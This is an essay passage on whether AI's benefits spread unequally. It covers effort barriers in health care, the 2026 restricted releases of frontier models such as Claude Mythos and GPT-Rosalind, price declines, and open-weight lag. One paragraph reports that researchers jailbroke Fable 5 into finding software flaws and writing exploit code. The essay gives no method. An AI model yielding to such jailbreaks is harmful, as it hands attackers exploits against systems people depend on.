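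Price doesn't explain the difference in use well, because more than 90% of the men had insurance and out-of-pocket medicine costs were low. But men without a college degree tended to have more physical jobs, where side effects are harder to bear than in desk work.

Hamilton and colleagues put this into a model in which each man chooses a treatment every six months and decides whether to work full time. In simplified form, the value of an option k is

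vₖ = uₖ + β · E[V | k].

Here uₖ is his wellbeing over the next six months, which depends on what he can buy, how ill he feels and how unpleasant it is to work in that state. E[V | k] is the expected value of the rest of his life if he chooses k, and β is the weight he gives to the future. HAART raises E[V | k] because it helps him survive, but it can lower uₖ.

Suppose taking the drug raises the value of a man's future from 85 to 90. A desk worker's next six months are worth 10 without the drug and 8 with it, so his total is 95 without it and 98 with it, and he takes it. A warehouse worker's next six months are also worth 10 without the drug, but only 3 with it if he has to load lorries while ill. His total is 95 without the drug and 93 with it, so he goes without. Both men know the drug is good for their health, and they care equally about the future.

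Hamilton and colleagues fitted the model to the records and found that feeling ill was about as unpleasant for men with degrees as for men without them, but that working while ill was worse for those without.

They then simulated a rule that forced every man to take HAART for six months. The chance of having a reasonably healthy immune system in the next period rose by 1.7% for men without degrees and by 1.0% for graduates, so the health gap narrowed slightly. But men without degrees became 4.1% less likely to work full time, compared with 1.6% for graduates. The expected value of their remaining lives fell by 2.8%, twice the percentage fall for graduates. In a clinical trial, the rule would count as a success because it improved health, but in the model it left both groups worse off.

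The rise in inequality is small, and it depends on the measure. On the model's scale, where the average man's life is worth 100, men without degrees lost 1.8 points and graduates lost 1.7. The absolute gap therefore hardly changed, and the ratio rose only from 1.73 to 1.75. Some of the loss results from the method, which counts having fewer options as a loss in itself.

The second simulation gave men who were not working an extra $10,000 over six months, about half the median income. It most affected men who had no degree and were not taking HAART. Those in fairly good health became about 81% more likely to take it, but their chance of staying healthy rose by only 0.2%, because most would have stayed healthy anyway. Those in poor health who were taking no medication became 21% more likely to use HAART and 13% more likely to be healthy in the next period. For graduates in the same position,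 the chance of being healthy rose by only about 5%. The payment narrowed the health gap without forcing anyone to take a drug, but it led some men to stop working. These figures are from the 2022 working paper. The summary of the journal version, *Medical Innovation and Health Disparities* (Hamilton, Hincapie and colleagues, 2026), includes the results of the mandate but not of the payment.

The argument's main weakness is that the model assumes men choose what is best for them, given what they expect to happen, so it cannot show whether some of them misjudged how much HAART would help. If a man skips the drug because he has heard that it doesn't work, the model would attribute his choice to a dislike of the side effects, even though better information could improve both his health and his life. Still, the men's jobs and the effect of the simulated payment are good reasons not to assume that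 someone who avoids a treatment is lazy or careless, since the same man might take it if he had sick pay.

"Diligence" is a misleading name for much of what separates people who benefit from people who don't. Some patients lack persistence, but others lack the skill to manage a complicated treatment, or have jobs that don't let them follow it. "Effort barrier" is a better name because it leaves open why the effort is harder for some people.

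### What this predicts for AI

If this view is right, giving everyone the same AI model for free would still leave large gaps in health and learning. The diabetes websites, classes and support groups in the TRIAD study are perhaps the nearest comparison to a free chatbot, because patients chose whether to use them. A third of college graduates used them, compared with a fifth of people who had not finished high school. If use of a free AI health adviser differed by education in the same way, the adviser would help many people but still widen the health gap between more and less educated people.

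Teaching people to use AI better might not be enough. *What impact do chronic disease self-management support interventions have on health inequity* reviewed programmes that teach patients to manage long-term illnesses. The limited evidence suggested that they may widen the health gap between richer and poorer patients unless they deal directly with what makes self-management hard for poorer patients. The review recommends paying more attention to how much work a treatment demands and how much the patient can take on.

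The diligence view predicts smaller gaps when AI supervises people or does the work for them. An AI system could do the job of the staff in the diabetes trial by noticing that a patient hasn't tested her blood sugar for three days, asking why, and telling a nurse if the readings look dangerous. Automation would leave her with less to remember. A pump that measured blood sugar and adjusted the insulin by itself would help a forgetful patient more than a careful one, because the careful one was already doing most of that work.

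Researchers should be able to test this by giving people with different levels of education two versions of the same AI tool, one that waits for questions and one that checks on them or completes tasks for them. If effort is the main barrier, the gap in results between education groups should be smaller with the second version. If the gap stays the same, the less educated group probably faces some other barrier, such as cost or a job that leaves no time for treatment.

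Hamilton and colleagues' warehouse worker would gain little from more supervision. An AI system that reminded him to take his pills would press him to do something he had good reason to avoid, and one that reported missed doses to his insurer could work much like the simulated mandate. He would gain more from an agent that helped him claim sick pay, or from a new drug with milder side effects.

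## The case that permission decides who gains

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic allowed only organisations it had picked to use its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Ordinary people could not get access through money or diligence. On the permission view, developers and governments will increasingly decide who may use the strongest AI, and everyone else will have to use something weaker.

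### The restricted releases of 2026

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands that nobody knew about. Attackers could use such flaws to break into computers, so Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could fix them. These included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more in June.

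The public went without the whole model, not only its hacking skills. Someone who wanted its help with a tax problem had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model.

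On 16 April OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that helps scientists search for drugs and plan experiments, but restricted who could use it. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure setting. Amgen and Moderna were among the early users. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, but buying a subscription does not automatically give access (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Ordinary people lost little directly, since they have no laboratories. Scientists without approval could still use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

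In June the US government also began restricting who could use Anthropic's models. Three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order even covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Americans lost Fable 5 as well, although the order allowed them to use it. Anthropic's older models kept working.

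The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and argued that the jailbreak was no reason to recall Fable 5. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after 19 days offline. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

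While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI held back its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent officials its customers' names and received feedback. OpenAI complied but said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

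The wider release had begun by 10 July. Until then the public was also waiting for Terra, a cheaper model in the same series that OpenAI described as about as good as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. The need for permission therefore kept ordinary users from getting that lower price for up to two weeks.

OpenAI also staggered the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. It gave selected organisations access first and promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities.

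### Why developers hold models back

An attacker needs only one flaw to get into a computer system, while a defender has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic considers this work, rather than finding the flaws, to be the current bottleneck. In one test, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write code that exploited an already disclosed Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If everyone had got the model on the same day, attackers might have used many of the flaws before anyone fixed them.

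On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Ordinary people who can't use the model also benefit from the head start, because their banks and phones run on the software that the partners are repairing.

The head start is worth less if other developers soon release equally capable models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity.

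In biology, the knowledge that helps cure a disease can also help someone cause one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom. A person planning an attack can present her questions as ordinary research, and a model cannot easily tell them from a real researcher's. For this reason, and because it judged that Fable 5 could give an attacker help she could find nowhere else, Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

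That is the company's own judgement, but researchers outside it see the same trend. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by SecureBio, a group that works on biological threats, reports a clear rise in models' scores on tasks relevant to biological risk.

A temporary restriction makes more sense for software than for biology. Companies can send out a fix for a flaw within days, but nobody can update the human body to resist a new virus. A limit on hacking help can therefore end once defenders have caught up, whereas a limit on biology help could last for years. Anthropic's rules have so far followed this pattern. By September, the company let the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. It still sent questions about life sciences research to weaker models.

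### Leicht's argument for lasting restriction

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Cut Off* that restriction will outlast the alarm over Mythos. He published the essay when it was still unclear what the US government would do. He sees three pressures that favor continued restriction.

One is security, which for Leicht includes distillation as well as hackers and biological weapons. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's stronger one. If rivals can copy a model within six months, its developer has little time to earn back what it spent. Leicht expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower access, which would also affect customers who pose no danger.

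Computing power is also in short supply. Microsoft can sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served someone else. Leicht argues that although efficiency gains make last year's model cheap, the newest one costs more than its predecessor did. That matters to anyone who needs the best model, such as a company defending itself against attackers who have it. If developers can't serve everyone, they have to choose whom to serve, and the US government may want American firms to come first.

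The last pressure is state interest. A government that can delay a model for security reasons can also use that power for other purposes, such as getting its way in trade talks. An intelligence agency that secretly relies on a software flaw might also want to delay a model that would expose the flaw. Foreign customers would have little leverage, since a developer short of chips does not badly need their business.

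Leicht expects these pressures to produce a queue. National security agencies would see a new model first, then trusted defenders, most of them American, and then companies that pass strict checks. Most other people would get it months later, in limited amounts or through products that restrict what they can do with it. By the time they could use it freely, those at the front of the queue would already have the next model.

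Leicht does not welcome this. He wants faster construction of data centres, and better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons so that developers have less to fear from wide release. He also suggests that America's allies offer cheap energy to data centres in return for guaranteed access.

Some of what happened next supports him. The government did intervene, and when Mythos 5 came back in late June, a set of American organisations got it first. Anthropic also limited how much people could use Fable 5. For a week after it returned, many subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it, and then they had to pay extra.

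Prices did not move as he expected. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2, a more capable model released in November, costs $8 and $40, or 68% less. The cost of a finished task may have fallen by less, since the newer model may use more tokens.

### How long the restrictions lasted

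The obvious reply to the permission view is that most of these restrictions were short.

| Model | What the public was waiting for | How long it waited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A public model of the same class | 9 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | The model's return after the export order | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model itself | 2 weeks at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model itself, for paying customers | Days, by OpenAI's plan |
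| GPT-Rosalind | The model itself | More than 7 months, and still waiting |

A two-week wait does a student almost no harm, because she can keep using the previous model. It does more harm if she is competing with someone who already has the new one. For example, a small software company could lose a contract to a rival that happened to be among the 20 or so approved organisations.

Developers have also become more selective about what they withhold. In April Anthropic kept a whole model from the public. Since June it has launched public and restricted versions of each new model together, differing only in their safeguards. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

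For most purposes, the public version, Fable 5.2, is now about as good as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of how well AI agents do scientific research. The difference comes from tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. But an average doesn't show who is worst affected, since the safeguards may block most of a toxin researcher's questions while an astronomer may never notice them.

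The record covers only eight months and does not rule out longer restrictions. The export order ended because Anthropic and the government reached an agreement, and the next dispute may take longer to settle. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that people outside the United States now know they can lose a leading model overnight.

### Organisations and individuals

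Most of these rules require approval of organisations rather than individuals, so a biologist can't get GPT-Rosalind through her expertise alone. Her employer has to apply, and it needs a contract with OpenAI, secure computers and someone to handle the compliance work. Moderna can manage this more easily than a laboratory with three staff, so richer organisations may be more likely to get permission.

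Individuals have a slightly better chance of access in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, but only organisations can get the tier for penetration testing. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

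Some scientists lacked permission to use more capable AI models even when the price fell. Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists at universities and non-profit institutions around the world, but its safeguards still limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models.

The export order, by contrast, sorted people by nationality. A company can improve its security to qualify for a programme, but a French student could do nothing to qualify under a rule that excluded foreigners.

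A rule that nobody outside the government can read is also hard to meet. An executive order of 2 June sets up voluntary previews of certain models by the US government before their release. RUSI points out that the threshold for which models count is classified. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models, but under published law. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, American officials could favour some companies over others. If they did, a company's connections would matter as much as its security.

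### Which gains depend on approval

Most gains in learning and thinking do not depend on approval. None of the 2026 restrictions singled out tutoring, writing or personal decisions. People lost help with these only while a whole model was unavailable, and even then they could use a slightly older one. Many would not have noticed the difference between the two models. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most often to look up basic information, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*.

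In Fable 5's first two months, its classifiers often diverted everyday health questions, such as those about a symptom or a laboratory result, to a weaker model. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on 7 August, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85% in its tests. People asking about a blood test should now rarely be sent to the weaker model. None of the 2026 restrictions reserved medical diagnosis for approved hospitals.

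Approval matters much more in drug development. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body, and designing a molecule that does this is an early step towards a new drug. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an experiment in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins for 12 targets and two outside organisations tested them in the lab. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. The public version sends this kind of work to an Opus model instead.

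But researchers may not need the strongest model. On a similar test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the weaker Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A biologist might lose more from the safeguards than from using the weaker model. OpenAI accepts that its standard safeguards get in the way of some useful research. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service, but only to select institutions.

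Patients don't need permission to take a drug that an approved company has found. They can also benefit from researchers who never applied for approval, such as the Westlake University team that found Mprosevir with an AI model built for the purpose. The restrictions have probably kept few drugs from patients so far.

Any loss to patients would come later, since a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a target to approval in the United States. Foreign laboratories waited about five months longer than American ones for GPT-Rosalind. If the model speeds up research, a foreign team's drug could arrive five months later than it would have with equal access. Patients would lose nothing if an equally good competing drug had already been approved.

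That is likely for diseases that many companies study, but less so for neglected ones. Suppose a small laboratory in Nigeria is the only one working on a promising treatment for Lassa fever, a viral disease found mainly in West Africa. Fable 5 still passed virology questions to a weaker model after the August update, and the laboratory may not have the contracts or security controls that the access programmes require. If no approved company takes up the work, patients will have no drug to benefit from.

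## The case that the gains spread to nearly everyone

If last year's AI model can correctly explain a patient's blood test, she loses nothing when a developer reserves this year's model for approved companies. Optimists think people will get most of the gains from AI without needing the newest model. They expect the price of any given level of ability to fall until nearly everyone can afford it, and new medicines to reach people who never use an AI model.

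### What AI leaders have promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought that in about the same time, people in poor countries should become substantially healthier than people in rich countries are today, even if rich countries are still ahead by then. He added that this would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and politics.

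OpenAI made a similar promise in October 2025, when it said its non-profit foundation would commit $25 billion to two areas, one of them curing diseases, so that everyone could benefit from better treatments. In June 2026 it objected to staged releases on the same grounds. That month OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also helped pool $500 million to retrain workers, Axios reports.

None of these promises sets a drug's price or requires a company to keep offering a free chatbot. The better argument for broad gains is that developers may be unable to keep a large lead even if they want to.

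### Why cheap models might catch up

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy makes this argument in a January 2026 brief, *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance*. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) supplies the mathematics. It compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training a model. The developer of the "meek" model never spends more than that, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year.

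They measure inequality by the difference between the two models' training loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

Loss falls as developers use more computing power, but with diminishing returns:

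L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. No model can get its loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes about 88 times as much computing.

Both developers also benefit from progress that costs them nothing. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year better chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's $1,000 therefore buys 3.9 times as much effective computing every year, while the big spender's effective computing grows 14-fold. The table applies the researchers' formula to both developers.

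| Year | Big spender's budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Big spender's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. After that, the big spender has so little room left to reduce its loss that the meek model catches up, even though the difference in spending keeps growing.

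Most people use models rather than train them, and the gap should close sooner for users. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each year the same amount of money can run a model nine times as large as the year before. Eventually that amount is enough to run the best model in existence, which closes the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly approached the best models on a leaderboard. But when the researchers compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing.

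### Does loss track usefulness?

The argument's main assumption is that two models with similar loss are similarly useful. Gundlach and colleagues support this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, on which scores rise along an S-shaped curve as loss falls. But no model can score above 100%, so scores on any such test must eventually converge. Two models that score 98% and 99% look almost equal, even though the first makes twice as many mistakes.

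The table has the same problem, because the absolute gap shrinks after year three while the relative gap keeps growing. The meek model's loss above the floor is 1.8 times the big spender's in year three, 7 times in year ten and 19 times in year fifteen.

In a follow-up with two colleagues, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson proved that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, but it usually persists on measures without one. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so she has little reason to pay for a better model once a cheap one is nearly always correct. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can manage, so a stronger model will always be worth more to him.

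Many people's needs are like the first engineer's. A man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure pills needs a correct answer, and a model can't do better than that. A company looking for new drugs is more like the second engineer, since it could always search further.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, the first stage, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A meek developer could match the leaders' loss and still have a much weaker product.

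### Is progress really shared?

The argument also depends on better algorithms reaching everyone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models, at roughly the scale of a meek developer, with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, slower than the 2.8-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. In their formula, the slower rate delays the widest gap by about a year but doesn't stop the convergence.

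Some advances help big spenders more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help small training runs little and large ones much more. Developers also keep some methods secret. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so as not to help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Fogelson and colleagues reply that the gap on limited measures will still close as long as some progress is shared, though it may take much longer.

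### The sudden fall in loss

In the MIT model, the leading developer's loss should fall by less each year, but OpenAI's fell faster in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

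This counts against the assumption of smooth, diminishing returns, at least for now. How much it matters for inequality depends on the cause. If OpenAI found methods that others will soon learn, cheap models will improve too, but if it can keep those methods secret, its lead could grow for years.

The fall may also be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's own figures fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

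Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no such break. That makes the sudden fall less alarming for anyone who hopes cheap models will catch up. But it also gives another reason to doubt that loss tracks usefulness, an assumption the MIT argument depends on.

### Falling prices

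In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked AI prices using test scores rather than loss. Since 2023, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). The cost of 1,000 questions fell from about $300 to 40 cents. This is a favorable example, since at the average rate the cost would have fallen only to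 about $6.40.

Other ways of measuring prices give much smaller falls. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected posted prices for 3,208 models and found that they fell by about 52% a year after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use more tokens. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* also uses the cost per task but finds that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

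One likely reason for the disagreement is that Roodman and CatalystNeuro track the cheapest model at each level of ability, while Zhu tracks the whole market. A clinic that needs only what last year's models could do can save a great deal by switching to the cheapest model that can do it, but one that always buys the newest reasoning model may save nothing.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, nobody can easily withdraw the model, so an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would not stop them from using it.

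In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies by field, and Barry found a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

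It is not clear that open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release this month. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more encouraging, putting the lag at about four months. It estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. For tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, either kind of model is good enough.

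Open models can also be cheaper. Mozilla reports that in September the best one trailed the closed leader by only three points on a capability index, at 60% of the price. A cheap model can be good value even if it fails more often. Suppose a closed model costs $1 a task and completes 85 of every 100, while an open one costs 10 cents and completes 65. Each success then costs $1.18 with the closed model and about 15 cents with the open one. The open model is a bargain for someone who can easily spot the failures, but less so for a patient who can't tell which answers are wrong.

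Few people could run Ergo at home, because it has over a trillion parameters. But smaller open models can run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis of the plant without a phone signal.

### Free and paying users

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI without paying. Axios reports that in July 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom more than 50 million paid, so about 94% used it for free. Price isn't keeping these people from a basic chatbot, though the figures don't show how good their free model was or whether it helped them.

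### When a lag of months matters

A delay of four months can still matter in a contest, such as two families' competition for the last place at a specialist clinic.

Fogelson and colleagues accept that their theorem offers no reassurance about winner-takes-all contests. Even if two models are converging, the stronger one is always slightly ahead, and that can be enough to win. Gundlach and colleagues also think that big spenders might keep increasing their lead in competitive settings, at least until their models play almost perfectly.

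Heavy use also stays expensive when a single answer is cheap. A patient may need one answer, while a drug company may want AI agents to assess a million molecules. At $2 per molecule, a small laboratory with $1,000 can assess 500 and a company with $2 million can assess a million. If the price falls 13-fold, the laboratory can assess 6,500 and the company 13 million. The laboratory is much better off, but the company can still assess 2,000 times as many molecules. This is the inequality in the quantity of agents that Sharp and colleagues described.

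The company's advantage could help patients, since a wider search may find a drug that the laboratory would have missed. Cheaper AI may lower the cost of finding it, but the company can still charge what it likes where no regulator or competitor stops it.

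## What makes a new technology widen or narrow the gap

A lower price can widen a health gap even when everyone pays it, so falling prices may not spread the gains from AI as optimists expect. The economists Goldman and Lakdawalla, in *Health Disparities and Medical Technology*, explain this with two people, one who uses two units of health care and one who uses one. If the price of a unit falls by $1, the first person gains $2 and the second gains $1. They circulated the paper in 2002 and published a revised version in 2005 as *A Theory of Health Disparities and Medical Technology*.

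In their theory, heavy users of care are usually richer and better educated, because good health lets them work more and each hour of their work pays more. School may have taught them to look after themselves, or they may always have been willing to wait for a payoff. Either way, they use more care, so they gain more when it gets cheaper.

The argument reverses if poorer people use the technology more. Poorer people are ill more often, and if twice as many of them need insulin, a price cut could help them more as a group.

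### Adding the patient's time

Patients also put time into their health, and some technologies make that time matter less. Before the typhoid vaccine, people protected themselves by boiling water and washing vegetables. If educated people did more of this, the vaccine removed one of their advantages.

Some diabetes technologies demand effort from patients, while others replace it. Home blood sugar kits allow tighter control, but only if patients prick their fingers several times a day and adjust their insulin to the results. Metformin, a drug for type 2 diabetes, comes in a form taken once a day. Goldman and Lakdawalla think the kits have probably widened the gap between more and less educated patients, and that a drug like metformin might not widen it.

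In their model, a person produces health H, measured as healthy time, from medical care m and her own time t:

H = m^a × t^b

Here a and b describe how much care and time contribute to her health. They add up to less than 1, so doubling both less than doubles her health. An hour of health is worth her wage w, a unit of care costs p, and an hour spent on her health costs her an hour's wage. She chooses m and t to maximize wH − pm − wt.

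At the best choice, her spending on care is a fraction a of the value of her health (pm = awH), and the time she spends on it is a fraction b of her healthy time (t = bH). Substituting these into the first equation gives

H = [a^a × b^b × (w/p)^a]^(1/(1−a−b))

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and care costs 1 per unit. A person who earns twice as much is then twice as healthy. The table shows what happens to two people with wages of 1 and 2 when care gets cheaper or simpler.

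| | Health at wage 1 | Health at wage 2 | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.179 | 0.358 | 0.179 | 2.00 |
| Price of care halves | 0.358 | 0.716 | 0.358 | 2.00 |
| Treatment gets simpler (b falls to 0.1) | 0.303 | 0.528 | 0.225 | 1.74 |

Halving the price doubles both people's health. The absolute gap doubles too, but the ratio stays at 2. No price cut that applies equally to both people can change the ratio in this model, because the price cancels out.

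With a simpler treatment, the higher earner has 1.74 times the lower earner's health instead of twice as much, but the absolute gap grows from about 0.18 to 0.22. The lower earner's health improves by 69% and the higher earner's by 48%, but the higher earner started with more, so her absolute gain is larger.

This example complicates the claim that simpler treatments narrow gaps. Goldman and Lakdawalla measure a disparity by how much health rises with the wage, which is an absolute measure, and they conclude that only time-saving innovations can reduce it. Here a time-saving innovation increases it. They do warn that the time-saving effect has to outweigh the innovation's other effects, and in this example it doesn't, because the simpler treatment also makes both people much healthier.

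The effect on the absolute gap depends on the price of care. If care costs 0.1 per unit instead of 1, the same simplification narrows the gap from 1.79 to 1.42. The lower earner becomes slightly healthier and the higher earner slightly less healthy, though she still prefers the simpler treatment because it saves her time and money. With these wages, the absolute gap narrows only if the price is below about 0.32. The ratio falls to 1.74 whatever the price.

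An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Health Disparities Across Education Groups*, concluded that even universal health insurance may worsen health inequality. That makes sense if everyone paid the same price for care beforehand, but often they didn't. Suppose the higher earner has insurance and pays 1 per unit, while the lower earner has none and pays 2. At the original values of a and b, the lower earner is then a quarter as healthy as the higher earner. Giving her the same insurance cuts the ratio between them from 4 to 2 and the absolute gap from 0.27 to 0.18. Removing a price barrier that only poor people face therefore narrows the gap on both measures.

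### Treatable and untreatable illness

If the theory is right, education should matter more for the health of people whose illnesses doctors can treat. Goldman and Lakdawalla tested this with a large American health survey from 1982 to 1996. They counted people as chronically ill if they reported high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma, arthritis or heart disease. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely college graduates were to report good health than people who had not finished high school.

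| Age | Chronically ill | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 31.9 | 10.8 |
| 45–54 | 43.6 | 17.2 |
| 65–69 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| 75 and over | 12.7 | 8.8 |

The true difference may be larger. The survey asked each person about only some illnesses, so "everyone else" includes some people with illnesses they weren't asked about.

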